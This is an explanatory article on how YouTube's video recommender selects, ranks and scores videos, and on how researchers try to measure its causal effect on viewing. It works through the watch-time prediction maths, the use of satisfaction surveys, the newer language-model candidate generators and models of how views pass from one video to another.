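# How YouTube-style video recommendation shapes what people watch

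## What a video recommender is, and what it would mean for it to steer people

A video recommender is the system that selects and orders the videos a platform shows to people who have not searched for them. YouTube, which Google owns, could hardly do without one at its scale. Its press page lists an average of more than 20 million uploads a day, over 200 billion daily views of Shorts (its short vertical videos), and billions of monthly logged-in users. *YouTube Extends Streaming Lead With 14% of TV Viewership in July* (Manfredi, 2026) cites figures from the ratings company Nielsen showing that YouTube had 14% of US television viewing that month, out of 49% for all streaming services combined. YouTube's share reached a record 15.8% in August, and its advertising brought in $11.2 billion between July and September, according to *YouTube ad revenue gains 9% to $11.2bn, its slowest growth of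 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

YouTube sells ads that run with its videos, so it has a commercial interest in how long people watch. People arguing about its recommender often conflate whether it changes what viewers watch with whether it does so against their wishes.

### Where YouTube recommends

YouTube makes most of its recommendations in three places. Homepage recommendations are the videos a viewer sees on opening YouTube. Sidebar recommendations appear beside the video now playing, and the first one, called "up next", may play automatically when the current video ends. The Shorts feed shows one full-screen clip at a time, and the viewer swipes to see another.

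The recommender uses different information in different parts of YouTube. According to YouTube's help page, the homepage relies mainly on a viewer's watch history, while the suggestion of what to play next depends mostly on the current video. YouTube personalises the Shorts feed using each viewer's history. Someone who turns watch history off and has little earlier history sees a homepage with a search bar, a menu and no recommendations.

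People also reach videos by searching, by looking through the channels they subscribe to, or by following a link from another site or a friend's message. In these cases the viewer, or the friend, has done more of the choosing. But these routes overlap with recommendation. The homepage mixes subscriptions and news in with its recommendations, and searches and subscriptions influence what the recommender offers later. YouTube's traffic reports for video makers don't fully separate the routes either. Their "browse features" category combines the homepage with the subscriptions page and the Watch Later list, and "suggested videos" covers links in video descriptions as well as the sidebar. Anyone who counts "views from recommendations" has to decide how to treat these mixed categories.

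### One evening on YouTube

Suppose that Ruth, who is learning Spanish, opens YouTube on her laptop at nine in the evening to do one lesson. The homepage fills with thumbnails, the small still pictures that represent videos. YouTube counts an impression when at least half of a thumbnail is visible for more than a second. Ruth scrolls past a dozen thumbnails, including one for a Spanish lesson, and clicks on a video of a man restoring a rusty axe. The proportion of a video's impressions, across all viewers, that lead to a view is its click-through rate. According to YouTube's guide for video makers, the site's systems also learn from the videos that viewers ignore or dismiss, such as the lesson Ruth scrolled past, and take account of the device and the time of day.

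Ruth watches the axe video to the end, which adds twelve minutes of watch time. The "Up next" video, a lamp restoration, starts without a click, and she watches four of its sixteen minutes. Then she goes back and likes the axe video, and on the homepage she marks a wrestling clip "not interested". Later, a friend sends her a link to a song. When she opens it, YouTube counts a view but no impression, because it does not count impressions on outside sites and apps.

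In bed, Ruth switches to the Shorts feed on her phone, where there are no thumbnails to choose from. For Shorts, YouTube reports how often the feed showed a clip and how often people watched it rather than swiped it away. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a 2026 study of one of China's largest short-video apps, notes that this full-screen design makes the user consider every recommended video at least briefly. On the homepage, by contrast, nobody can be sure that Ruth even saw the Spanish lesson.

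Finally, YouTube asks Ruth to rate the axe video from one to five stars. According to YouTube's blog post on its recommendation system, time spent on a video counts as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Since not everyone answers, YouTube trains a model on the replies to predict how other viewers would have rated a video, and it holds some replies out of training to check the predictions. Ruth's rating and the model's predictions are both satisfaction signals. Clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits are called engagement. The ranking system scores videos by predicting how a viewer will respond to them, and it uses both kinds of signal.

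### What Ruth watches and what she says she wants

By eleven o'clock Ruth has watched a lot of axe restoration videos and no Spanish lessons. Her revealed preference, what she appears to want judging by her behaviour, is for the axe videos. Her stated preference, what she says she wants when someone asks her or tells the platform through a setting or button, is for the lesson. The engineer in YouTube's blog post admits to much the same habit of watching random videos late at night when there was a language to learn or a cooking tutorial to follow.

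I see no good reason to assume in advance that one of these is the real preference and the other is noise.

 

Ruth's viewing depends on what the page showed her, and she chose the videos while tired, one click at a time. Her stated preferences may partly reflect how she likes to see herself. They can also conflict with each other. She wanted Spanish at nine but may honestly give the axe video five stars at eleven. That rating concerns one video, while her plan concerned the whole evening, so a high satisfaction score cannot show whether she spent the evening as she wished.

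Researchers can also ask less directly. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which covers social media news, not video, had young American adults design feeds for imagined people based on stated values. It attributes the gap partly to the commercial incentives behind engagement-driven ranking and to how little users can do to intervene. On that account, Ruth's two hours of watching videos about axes reflect how the page is set up as well as her willpower.

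### Three claims that people run together

The weakest claim is that recommendations account for many views. To test it, a researcher needs a record of how each view began and a rule for unclear cases, such as the lamp video that started by itself. YouTube has such records, and it reports that recommendations account for more viewing than either subscriptions or search. If "account for" doesn't mean "cause", testing the claim doesn't require a counterfactual, meaning what the same person would have watched with different recommendations or none.

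A stronger claim is that recommendations change what people watch. Testing it requires comparing what people watched with what they would have watched without the recommendations. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, explain why with the example of an Amazon shopper who looks at winter gloves and then clicks on a recommended hat. If we count clicks, we attribute the visit to the recommender, but someone buying gloves in winter might well have searched for a hat anyway. They call this correlated demand, and it is hard to avoid because recommenders often find their suggestions by looking for things that the same people already like.

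The amount of viewing that comes through recommendations can differ widely from the amount that recommendations add. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Ruth watches 100 minutes of video in an evening, 70 of them on videos she reached through recommendations. Without recommendations, she would have watched 80 minutes through search and subscriptions. Recommendations therefore added 20 minutes to her viewing, although counting clicks would put it at 70. They could still have a large effect on which videos she watches, if she would have spent the 80 minutes on quite different ones. Click counts can also understate the effect, because when Ruth discovers a channel on the homepage and subscribes to it, her later viewing of that channel is counted as subscription viewing.

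Nobody can observe both W₁ and W₀ for Ruth on the same evening. Experimenters instead divide many viewers at random into groups, give each group different recommendations, and compare the groups' averages. The effect depends on what replaces the present recommender. It could be an empty homepage, a list of the most popular videos, or a list of new uploads from subscribed channels, and Ruth would behave differently with each.

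Sharma and colleagues describe a way to estimate a recommendation's effect when no experiment is possible. They look for a product page with a sudden jump in visitors that recommends a product for which demand stayed flat. If 10,000 extra people arrive and 300 extra clicks go to the recommended product, the recommendation caused about 3 clicks per 100 extra visitors. The estimate is unreliable if demand for the recommended product also rose. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, interest in his older books may have risen too, so clicks from the new book to the old ones would be weak evidence of the recommendation's effect.

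The most serious claim is that recommendations move people away from what they say they want. A gap between Ruth's plan and her evening is not enough to show this. If she would otherwise have spent those two hours watching a television drama, she would have learned no Spanish either way. If she would have done a twenty-minute lesson, the recommender kept her from something she wanted to do. The recommender could also help her by suggesting a good teacher she would never have found. A test has to record what people want, preferably before they start watching, and then compare how close they come to it under different recommendations. Asking only afterwards is risky, because months of viewing may have changed their answers.

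### Four kinds of study

In a platform experiment, the company randomly assigns users to different versions of its recommender and compares what they do. The users are real and numerous, and the company can alter any part of the ranking. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) rates this as the strongest way to identify causes, but adds that such experiments are rare and depend on the platform's discretion. The main limitation is therefore that outsiders learn only about the experiments a company chose to run and release. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that even academic partners cannot make the changes themselves. A company's logs also hold far more about what people did than about what they had hoped to do.

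A panel study records what a sample of real people watch over weeks or months. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), participants used a browser extension that logged the address and time of each page they viewed. It also saved copies of the YouTube video pages, which showed the recommendations on them. The researchers used the page viewed just before a video to infer how the participant reached it. This method suits the question of where views come from, but Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues object in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) that a panel cannot reveal what a person would have watched without recommendations. They also object that panels record clicks and not what the platform offered, but the 2022 study largely avoids this problem for the sidebar because it saved the pages.

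Sock puppets are automated accounts that watch videos by a fixed rule while researchers record what YouTube recommends to them. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran them from machines in Kyrgyzstan, with the browser language set to Kyrgyz, and collected homepage, search, autoplay and sidebar results separately. It used each account only once so that no history carried over. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sent its accounts to news articles on other sites, then back to YouTube to see whether the homepage had changed. Researchers can control these accounts' histories exactly, but scripts don't have preferences or lose interest as people do. The main limitation of this method is that it can't show which recommended videos a person would watch.

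Hosseinmardi and colleagues try to narrow that gap by giving four automated accounts the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then watches the videos the person went on to watch, while the others choose only from the recommendations, taking the up-next video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. Ordinary audits lack this comparison. However, it can't show what the person would have watched without recommendations, because they were using YouTube with its recommender switched on.

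The remaining approach is to recruit volunteers and alter what they see, usually with a browser extension that rearranges or hides items after the platform has sent them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) did this on Facebook, X and Reddit, but not on a video service. Its 9,386 consenting adults received one of five alternative rankings or none, and answered several rounds of surveys. Because researchers can question the same people whose feeds they change, this design comes closest to testing whether recommendations pull people away from their stated wishes. Its main limitation is that the extension cannot change how the platform itself ranks or distributes content, as Condom-Tibau and colleagues note. They also note that people who agree to install an extension may differ from those who do not. An extension in Ruth's laptop browser would also have no effect on the Shorts she watches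 in the app on her phone.

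## How the ranking system decides what to show

When Ruth opened the homepage, YouTube had to choose quickly from billions of videos. A model detailed enough to predict her response to a particular video takes too much computation to run on all of them, so YouTube works in stages. Fast, rough methods first cut the catalogue to a few hundred videos, which engineers call candidate generation. A slower, more accurate model then scores and sorts those videos, which is called ranking, and further rules adjust the sorted list. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) described a separate neural network for each of the two main stages, and YouTube still divides the work this way.

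### From billions of videos to one list

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) explains how the pipeline fills the sidebar. Several candidate generators run side by side. One finds videos on the same topic as the current video, another finds videos that people have often watched along with it, and another uses the viewer's own history. YouTube pools the results. The lamp restoration that followed Ruth's axe video could have come from any or all of these generators.

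A Spanish lesson shares no topic with axe restoration, and few people watch the two together, so probably only her own history could have led a generator to retrieve it. The ranking model never scores a video that no generator retrieves, however much the viewer would have liked it.

The ranking model uses information about the candidate video, the current video and the context, including the viewer's location, to predict how likely the viewer is to click, watch, like or dismiss each candidate. It scores each candidate separately. Zhao and colleagues chose this method because it is fast, but they acknowledge that comparing candidates with one another could produce more varied lists, though it would take more computation. The weakness of scoring videos separately is that similar videos get similar scores. If Ruth is likely to click on one axe restoration, she is likely to click on any of ten,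 so all ten get high scores.

A later step can break up such runs. *The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) describes a recommender that already filtered its list for diversity, according to passages quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google Uses Amazon's Algorithm For YouTube's Recommendation Engine*.

Other rules deliberately override the predictions. YouTube demotes videos it classes as borderline, meaning they nearly break its content rules. Human evaluators judge some videos, and a model trained on their judgements assesses the rest of the site. In 2015 the company also began demoting sensational tabloid videos on the homepage. It reports that when it demoted such videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits.

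That seems odd, since the ranking model had presumably placed those videos high because it predicted that people would respond to them. Its predictions may have been right about each video but failed to account for annoyed viewers later closing the site or coming back less often. YouTube gives too little detail about the test to confirm this.

### From popularity to watch time

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everybody the same page of results. According to YouTube, few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and from links on other sites. Co-viewing gave the company a way to personalise recommendations. If many people watched both a tennis match and a jazz concert, the system could treat the two as related and offer the concert to someone who had watched only the match, without needing any information about what either video contained.

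Davidson and colleagues, as quoted by Search Engine Land, reported that co-viewing recommendations performed at 207% of the level of the "Most Viewed" page, and that recommendations accounted for about 60% of all video clicks from the homepage. The Most Viewed page is a weak baseline for the 207% figure because it was not tailored to the viewer.

Davidson and colleagues judged their recommendations by clicks, session length, and how many clicks led people to watch a substantial part of a video. Tracking these did not mean that the system ranked videos by them. In an August 2012 post, YouTube conceded that it had designed its search and suggestion features to drive views. This rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even with a misleading thumbnail, whether or not anyone kept watching.

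That year YouTube added watch time to its recommendations. The company says views immediately fell by 20%, while the 2012 post reports an immediate rise in total viewing time. According to the post, YouTube favoured suggestions that would increase viewing time on both the next video and "successive views thereafter".

Some video makers had been trimming their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others had been padding theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. YouTube told both groups that their tactics could backfire, because ranking depended on how much a video contributed to a longer viewing session.

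The post treats longer viewing as a sign that people are happier with what they find, and adds that it brings partners more revenue. The revenue claim is straightforward, but the inference about happiness is much weaker, and YouTube later backed away from it. In YouTube's 2021 blog post, vice-president of engineering Cristos Goodrow concedes that not all watch time is equal.

### How a yes-or-no model learns to predict minutes

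To rank by watch time, YouTube needed to predict how many minutes of viewing each impression would bring. Training a model to predict this directly is awkward because most impressions bring no click, and so no minutes, while a few bring an hour. Covington and Adams instead adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone will click.

Logistic regression works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance of a click gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Training normally counts every impression equally, but Covington and Adams weighted each clicked impression by its watch time and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains why this makes the odds approximate expected watch time.

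The argument is short. Suppose YouTube shows a video N times to similar viewers and gets k clicks, and the viewer behind click i watches for Tᵢ minutes. Write ΣTᵢ for the total minutes. The model has to choose a number q between 0 and 1, and training picks the q that makes this weighted error as small as possible:

error = −(ΣTᵢ) log q − (N − k) log(1 − q)

The error is smallest where its slope with respect to q is zero, which gives ΣTᵢ/q = (N − k)/(1 − q). Rearranging:

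q/(1 − q) = ΣTᵢ/(N − k)

So the learned odds are the total minutes watched divided by the number of impressions that nobody clicked. Now divide the top and bottom by N. The top becomes the average watch time per impression, E[T], with unclicked impressions counted as zero minutes. The bottom becomes 1 − p, where p is the click-through rate:

odds = E[T]/(1 − p)

When the click probability p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the odds nearly equal the expected watch time. The model's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube exponentiates it and ranks videos by the result. It doesn't convert the output into the probability q, because q is no longer the probability of a click.

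Suppose three videos get 1,000 impressions each. The figures are invented.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | Actual minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 200 | 200/900 = 0.22 | 0.20 |
| B | 40 | 8 | 320 | 320/960 = 0.33 | 0.32 |
| C | 300 | 1 | 300 | 300/700 = 0.43 | 0.30 |

A would rank above B by clicks, with 100 viewers to B's 40, but ranking by the learned odds puts B first because its viewers watched for 320 minutes in total, compared with 200 for A's. Minutes per click alone would be a poor guide, since a video with five clicks of 20 minutes each gets only 100 minutes of viewing from its 1,000 impressions.

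The approximation is inaccurate for video C, which brings fewer minutes than B but gets the highest odds of the three. This happens because 30% of viewers click on it and the formula divides by the 70% who don't. The error always favours videos with high click-through rates, even though the system is meant to stop rewarding clicks for their own sake. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* includes a simulation of the same problem. With clicks on about one impression in a thousand, the estimate matched the true average almost exactly. With clicks on half of all impressions, the estimate was 12.6, while the true average was 6.3.

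The method therefore suits a page of thumbnails, where people scroll past most of the videos. In a feed like Shorts, clips start playing by themselves, so a "click" is no longer rare. TikTok-like platforms have adapted the method by using a less common event instead, such as watching beyond a certain length of time.

### Combining several predictions into one score

By 2019 the ranking model was predicting several kinds of behaviour at once. Zhao and colleagues divide them into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and survey ratings. For each candidate video, the system multiplies the predictions together, with weights that control how much each one matters. Engineers tune the weights by hand to get the best results on engagement and satisfaction together, but Zhao and colleagues do not give the values.

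The weight given to each prediction can change which video ranks first, even when the predictions stay the same. In another example with invented numbers, video A has a predicted watch time of 0.22 minutes per impression and an 80% chance of a high rating, while video B has 0.33 minutes and a 50% chance. If the system multiplies the two predictions, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.17, so A ranks first. If it halves the weight of satisfaction by taking the square root of the probability of a high rating before multiplying, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.23, so B ranks first.

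Predicting several things with one network also causes a technical problem, because what helps it predict clicks may make it worse at predicting ratings. Zhao and colleagues gave the network several small sub-networks, called experts, and let each prediction use its own mixture of them. In a live test on YouTube, the version with eight experts raised engagement, measured as time spent on recommended videos, by 0.45% and survey-based satisfaction by 3.07%. Part of this gain came from using a bigger model. An ordinary network that used the same amount of computation raised engagement by 0.1% and satisfaction by 1.89%, so the clearest benefit of the experts was in engagement.

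The same work deals with position. People tend to click on what is near the top of a list, partly because it is near the top. If the model takes those clicks at face value, it learns that the videos already at the top are the best ones and keeps them there. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that sees a video's position and the type of device, since position matters differently on a phone and a laptop. During training, the system adds the side network's output to the main network's:

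log-odds of a click = value of the video to this viewer + effect of position

The side network can account for the clicks a video gets because of its place on the page. When the system ranks new videos, it leaves the position blank. Adding the side network raised engagement by 0.24% in a live test. Giving the position to the main network as an input instead lowered engagement by 0.07%.

The correction can account for Ruth seeing a video in ninth place rather than first, but it can't reveal how she would have responded to a video that YouTube never showed her. Zhao and colleagues say that other biases, some of them unknown, remain in the training data.

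### Looking past the next video

The 2012 post had promised to consider later views as well as the next one, but a model trained on single impressions isn't well suited to that. Reinforcement learning is. It is a family of methods for training a system to choose actions that bring the highest total reward over a sequence. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google applied it to YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which builds on their method, states the goal as maximising the expected discounted return:

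return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is minutes watched and γ is 0.9. If a viewer watches one video for ten minutes and then leaves, that video's return is 10. If she watches another for only four minutes, but it leads to two more that she watches for eight minutes each, its return is 4 + 7.2 + 6.5, or about 17.7. A model that maximized only the immediate reward would choose the first video.

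The "longer-term" total includes only rewards that engineers have defined and that appear in the recorded sequence. Ruth's wish to speak Spanish by the summer would affect it only if some logged behaviour reflected that wish.

Chen and colleagues also had to train the new recommender on records that an older one had produced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation they used to show the problem this causes. Ten videos are worth from 1 to 10 points, and the old recommender favours the worst, showing the 1-point video ten times in every 55 choices and the 10-point video once. A new recommender trained on these records without any correction shows each video in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old one showed it. The best video (10 × 1) and the worst (1 × 10) therefore each appear about 4.5% of the time, while the videos worth 5 and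 6 points appear most often.

The remedy is to weight each record by the probability that the new recommender would make that choice, divided by the probability that the old one would. Choices that the old recommender rarely made then count for more, and in the simulation the new recommender finds the best video. But if one video is worth 10 points and another 9, this correction gives nearly all the probability to the 10-point video, which makes little sense for a page that shows several. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted the method for lists, and in a simulation with two places, the 9-point video kept about 40% of the probability.

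### How satisfaction surveys enter the ranking

A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Fortune also reported two newer internal measures, total time on the site and "quality watch time". By then the company was clearly using satisfaction alongside viewing time.

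Few views receive a star rating. Social Media Today reports that YouTube sends out millions of surveys every month, but Shorts now get 200 billion views a day, so even 100 million surveys a month would cover only about one Shorts view in 60,000. For nearly all views, the satisfaction signal is therefore a prediction based on other ratings and on behaviour such as sharing.

According to YouTube's blog post, the survey also asks people why they gave a particularly low or high rating. The post doesn't explain how the company decides whom to ask, or give the response rate. This matters because people who answer may differ from people who don't. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020), published by Google, addresses this problem. Suppose YouTube surveys 1,000 viewers of a video, of whom 500 liked it and 500 didn't. If 5% of those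 who liked it answer but only 1% of the others do, YouTube gets 25 good ratings and 5 bad ones. The video then appears to have satisfied 83% of its viewers, when it satisfied 50%.

The replies that YouTube holds back to check its predictions would not reveal this error, because they also come from people who chose to answer. A common remedy is to estimate how likely each viewer was to respond and give more weight to replies from viewers who were unlikely to. This works only if the data contain enough information to predict who responds.

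YouTube's help page now lists two goals for the system: helping viewers find videos they want to watch, and maximising their long-term satisfaction. Beaupré, a YouTube director quoted by PPC Land, describes the aim as long-term user value, which the company judges partly by whether people return. He gives the example of a viewer who keeps watching a video, hoping for something that never comes. The watch time would count in the video's favour, but the viewer's response to a survey might not.

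Beaupré also says that no single metric is a good indicator of value. PPC Land reports that YouTube has no fixed weighting of its signals. One reason, according to YouTube's blog post, is that the system gives less weight to shares from someone who shares every video they watch, including ones they rate at one or two stars. YouTube therefore could not publish one simple list of weights, but it could publish how much a predicted high rating typically counts compared with an extra minute of viewing. It has not done so, and outsiders can confirm that satisfaction is in the formula but do not know how often it changes what appears on the page.

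### Language models in the pipeline

The newest published changes are to how the system finds candidates. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted a Gemini language model to this task, and YouTube uses the model for both long videos and Shorts. Older candidate generators give every video an arbitrary number and store a separate set of learned values for it. These values capture past viewing well for popular videos, but there is little data to learn them from when a video has few viewers.

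PLUM instead gives each video a short series of codes based on its content, which He and colleagues call a Semantic ID. The first code comes from a set of 2,048, the next from a set of 1,024, and each further code adds finer detail that the earlier ones missed. Ruth's axe and lamp restorations might share their first code and differ after that. Training also makes the codes more similar for videos that people often watch together, so PLUM still uses the co-viewing idea from 2010.

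He and colleagues then train the language model on a mixture that is half watch histories and half information about videos, such as titles and captions, so that it links the codes to ordinary words. Finally, they train it to use a viewer's recent history to produce the codes of the video that the viewer clicked next. At the input length they tested, this history can include roughly the last 100 videos. When someone visits YouTube, the model generates several series of codes, and the system looks up the matching videos. Fewer than 5% of the series don't match a real video.

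PLUM's improvement comes mostly from extra training on YouTube data, and less from starting with a language model. In a test, He and colleagues measured how often the video a person watched next was among the model's top ten suggestions. The rate was 19% for a model with neither a language-model start nor the YouTube training. Starting from a language model raised it to 23%, the YouTube training alone raised it to 27%, and the two together raised it to 28%.

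In the live test, the researchers added PLUM's candidate videos to the existing pool. For comparison, they gave the best existing generator the same number of extra places, so that a larger pool alone could not explain any advantage for PLUM.

| Change compared with the enlarged existing system | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Click-through rate | +0.76% | +4.96% |
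| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

He and colleagues also compared the videos that each generator supplied. PLUM's long videos had a click-through rate 1.42 times as high, but people watched each for only 0.72 times as long. Multiplying the two gives a watch time per impression 1.02 times as high, which is almost unchanged. Viewers finished a larger share of each video, which suggests that PLUM was finding shorter ones. For Shorts, both figures rose, and their product was about 1.5. PLUM also spread its impressions across many more videos. The number of different videos that made up 95% of impressions was 2.6 times as large for long videos and 13 times as large for Shorts.

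The language model changes which videos reach the ranking stage, but engineers still decide what counts as a good result. Training favours some clicks over others according to a reward that He and colleagues call "handcrafted", and they don't publish its formula.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, use a language model to describe a viewer's interests. Most of the team work at Google, and they tested the method on an unnamed video platform with billions of users. The system sorts a person's watch history into groups of similar videos and gives the model a few titles from each. The grouping makes the descriptions more specific. For one person, the model produced "bengali tv shows" when the titles were listed in the order they were watched, but it named individual series when the titles were grouped.

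The model also suggests new topics related to each interest. For Ruth, it might list "restoring old hand tools" as an interest and suggest knife-making as a new topic. On each visit, the system picks one existing interest and one new topic at random and looks for videos that match them. Those videos then compete with all the other candidates in the ordinary ranking stage. To keep costs down, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one. The system updates each profile in the background so that viewers don't have to wait.

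Wang and colleagues ran the live test for over 30 days against the platform's full existing recommender. Watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Most of the gain in satisfied watch time came from people who used the platform less. Videos from the new topics got 41% fewer impressions than videos from existing interests, but viewers were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking stage has difficulty surfacing new topics. They may be right, but the ranking stage had already removed the least promising of these videos, and a stricter filter would leave videos that people watch more often even if the two groups had started out equally good.

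Netflix has gone further by using a language model for the ranking itself. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) converts a member's history into text and scores the whole Netflix catalogue in one pass. It did better than Netflix's existing ranking model in a large live test. Netflix can score every title because it has far fewer than YouTube. In the PLUM paper, He and colleagues mention ranking only as a possible future use.

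### What a gain of 0.04% means

A 0.04% rise in watch time adds less than a second and a half a day for someone who watches an hour a day, which is far too little to notice. But people watch over 1 billion hours of YouTube a day, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cristos Goodrow* episode, from around 2020, and 0.04% of that is 400,000 hours. The extra viewing means more advertising, and a company that tests many changes can collect many small gains. These gains may not add up in full, because one improvement may capture viewing that another would have brought anyway.

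Wang and colleagues compared a very good recommender with the same recommender plus one new source of candidate videos, so their comparison doesn't measure how much the recommender affects viewing overall. People in the comparison group still had a full page of personalised suggestions. If the new feature found Ruth a knife-making video, the old system would probably have found her something else to watch for nearly as long.

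In the earlier hypothetical evening, Ruth watched 100 minutes with recommendations and would have watched 80 without them. A feature that raised her viewing by 0.04% would take her from 100 minutes to 100.04. An experiment on that feature would measure only the extra 0.04 minutes, and the result would be the same whether she would have watched 40, 80 or 100 minutes without the recommender. PLUM's gains and those that Zhao and colleagues reported in 2019 have the same limitation.

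## How views pass from one video to another

The lamp restoration started playing after the axe restoration, so researchers call the axe video the referrer of Ruth's view. If many people follow the same path, the lamp video's audience depends partly on how many people watch the axe video. Some of the lamp video's viewers then go on from it to other videos. Researchers can't tell from tests of small ranking changes how much viewing comes from referrals like these, so they have tried to count it directly.

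*Understanding social media recommendation algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes three ways for a post to spread. It can go to the author's subscribers, people can share it with each other, or an algorithm can show it to people with similar interests. YouTube relies heavily on the algorithm and says that, unlike other platforms, it doesn't use people's social networks to connect them with videos. A video can therefore gain a large audience without anybody sharing it, for instance because YouTube lists it beside an already popular video.

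### The first measurements

In *The impact of YouTube recommendation system on video views* (2010), Zhou, Khemmarat and Gao collected data from YouTube's public pages and compared the sources of each video's views. The sources included search, the front page and "related video" links, the sidebar recommendations of the time. Search brought the most views overall, and related-video links brought about 30%, but related-video links were the main source of views for the majority of videos.

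Both findings can be true because a few very popular videos dominate the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that YouTube has one hit and nine obscure videos:

| | Search | Related links | Other | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hit | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Each obscure video | 50 | 120 | 30 | 200 |
| All ten together | 6,450 | 3,080 | 2,270 | 11,800 |

Related links bring 60% of the views of each obscure video but only 26% of all views, because most of the hit's viewers searched for it. Averaging the ten videos' individual shares gives 56%. The difference between these two figures may explain why people have reported the 2010 result so differently. *A Study of YouTube recommendation graph based on measurements and stochastic tools* (Portilla, Reiffers and colleagues, 2015) describes it as showing that recommendations supply 40–60% of a video's views, which could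 be right for a typical video even if recommendations supply 30% of all views.

Zhou and colleagues also found a strong correlation between a video's views and the average views of its top referrers. This correlation would appear if YouTube tended to list hits beside other hits, even if a place beside a hit did not make a video popular. There is evidence that YouTube did tend to list them together. In July 2012 Portilla and colleagues picked 1,000 videos at random and looked at the videos recommended beside them. On a logarithmic scale, the average views of the top three recommendations rose almost one for one with the views of the video itself, and the relationship explained about 83% of the variation. For the top fifteen recommendations it explained only 26%, so the match in popularity was closest at the top of the list, where people click most.

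### Adding up the views that links pass on

A list of referrers shows only the last step of a viewer's path. If someone goes from a music video to an interview and then to a concert recording, the concert's statistics list only the interview as the source of that view. In 2011 Zhou's group published a model that traces views back to where they started.

The model divides views into two kinds. Injected views, V_I, begin outside the related-video links, for example with a search or a link on another site. Propagated views, V_P, come from clicks on related videos. The matrix P holds the click-through rates between videos, so P(1,2) is the probability that someone watching video 1 goes on to video 2 through a link. (This differs from the click-through rate on impressions described earlier, since it counts clicks per view of the first video.)

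After one click, the injected views have produced V_I P further views. Those viewers may click again, producing V_I P², and so on:

V_P = V_I P + V_I P² + V_I P³ + …

This is the matrix version of a geometric series. For an ordinary number p below 1, the sum 1 + p + p² + … equals 1/(1 − p). For matrices, the corresponding sum I + P + P² + … equals (I − P)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. Subtracting I removes the injected views themselves and leaves only the propagated ones:

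V_P = V_I((I − P)⁻¹ − I)

The sum is finite only if the views die out as people keep clicking, which means every eigenvalue of P must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. This holds whenever each row of P adds up to less than 1, meaning that some of the people watching each video stop there. Two videos can recommend each other in a loop, as long as some viewers drop out on each round.

Suppose videos 1, 2 and 3 have 1,000, 100 and 0 injected views. Suppose also that 10% of the people watching video 1 go on to video 2, 20% of those watching video 2 go on to video 3, and there are no other links.

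| | Injected views | Propagated views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Video 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Video 3 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Video 2 gains 100 views from video 1, which doubles its audience to 200. Video 3 gets 20% of those 200 views, or 40. Video 3's owner would see 40 views from video 2 and none from video 1, although half of those viewers started at video 1. If video 1 lost its injected views, video 3 would lose half its audience, even though its referrer would still be video 2.

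A simplified version of the model, in which every view on YouTube leads to 0.3 further views through related links, gives a rough idea of how many steps these views take. Those links would then produce 30% of all views, as in the 2010 measurements. One injected view would lead to 0.3 views at the first step, 0.09 at the second, 0.027 at the third, and so on. Direct referrers would therefore account for 70% of the propagated views, videos two steps away for 21%, and longer paths for 9%. The share from longer paths would be higher if some groups of videos, such as songs by one band or episodes of a series, were much better than others at keeping people clicking.

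In the model, a link from a popular video can bring more views than a link from an obscure one, even if a smaller share of viewers click it. The number of views a link passes on is the referrer's audience multiplied by the click-through rate, and audiences vary enormously. In the example, video 2 has twice the click-through rate of video 1 but passes on only 40 views, while video 1 passes on 100.

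The model's main simplification is that everyone watching a video is equally likely to click on a given link, however they arrived. Someone who searched for how to fix a tap may leave once it is fixed, while someone who has already clicked through four videos is probably willing to watch a fifth. The model also holds click-through rates fixed, although YouTube keeps changing which videos it recommends.

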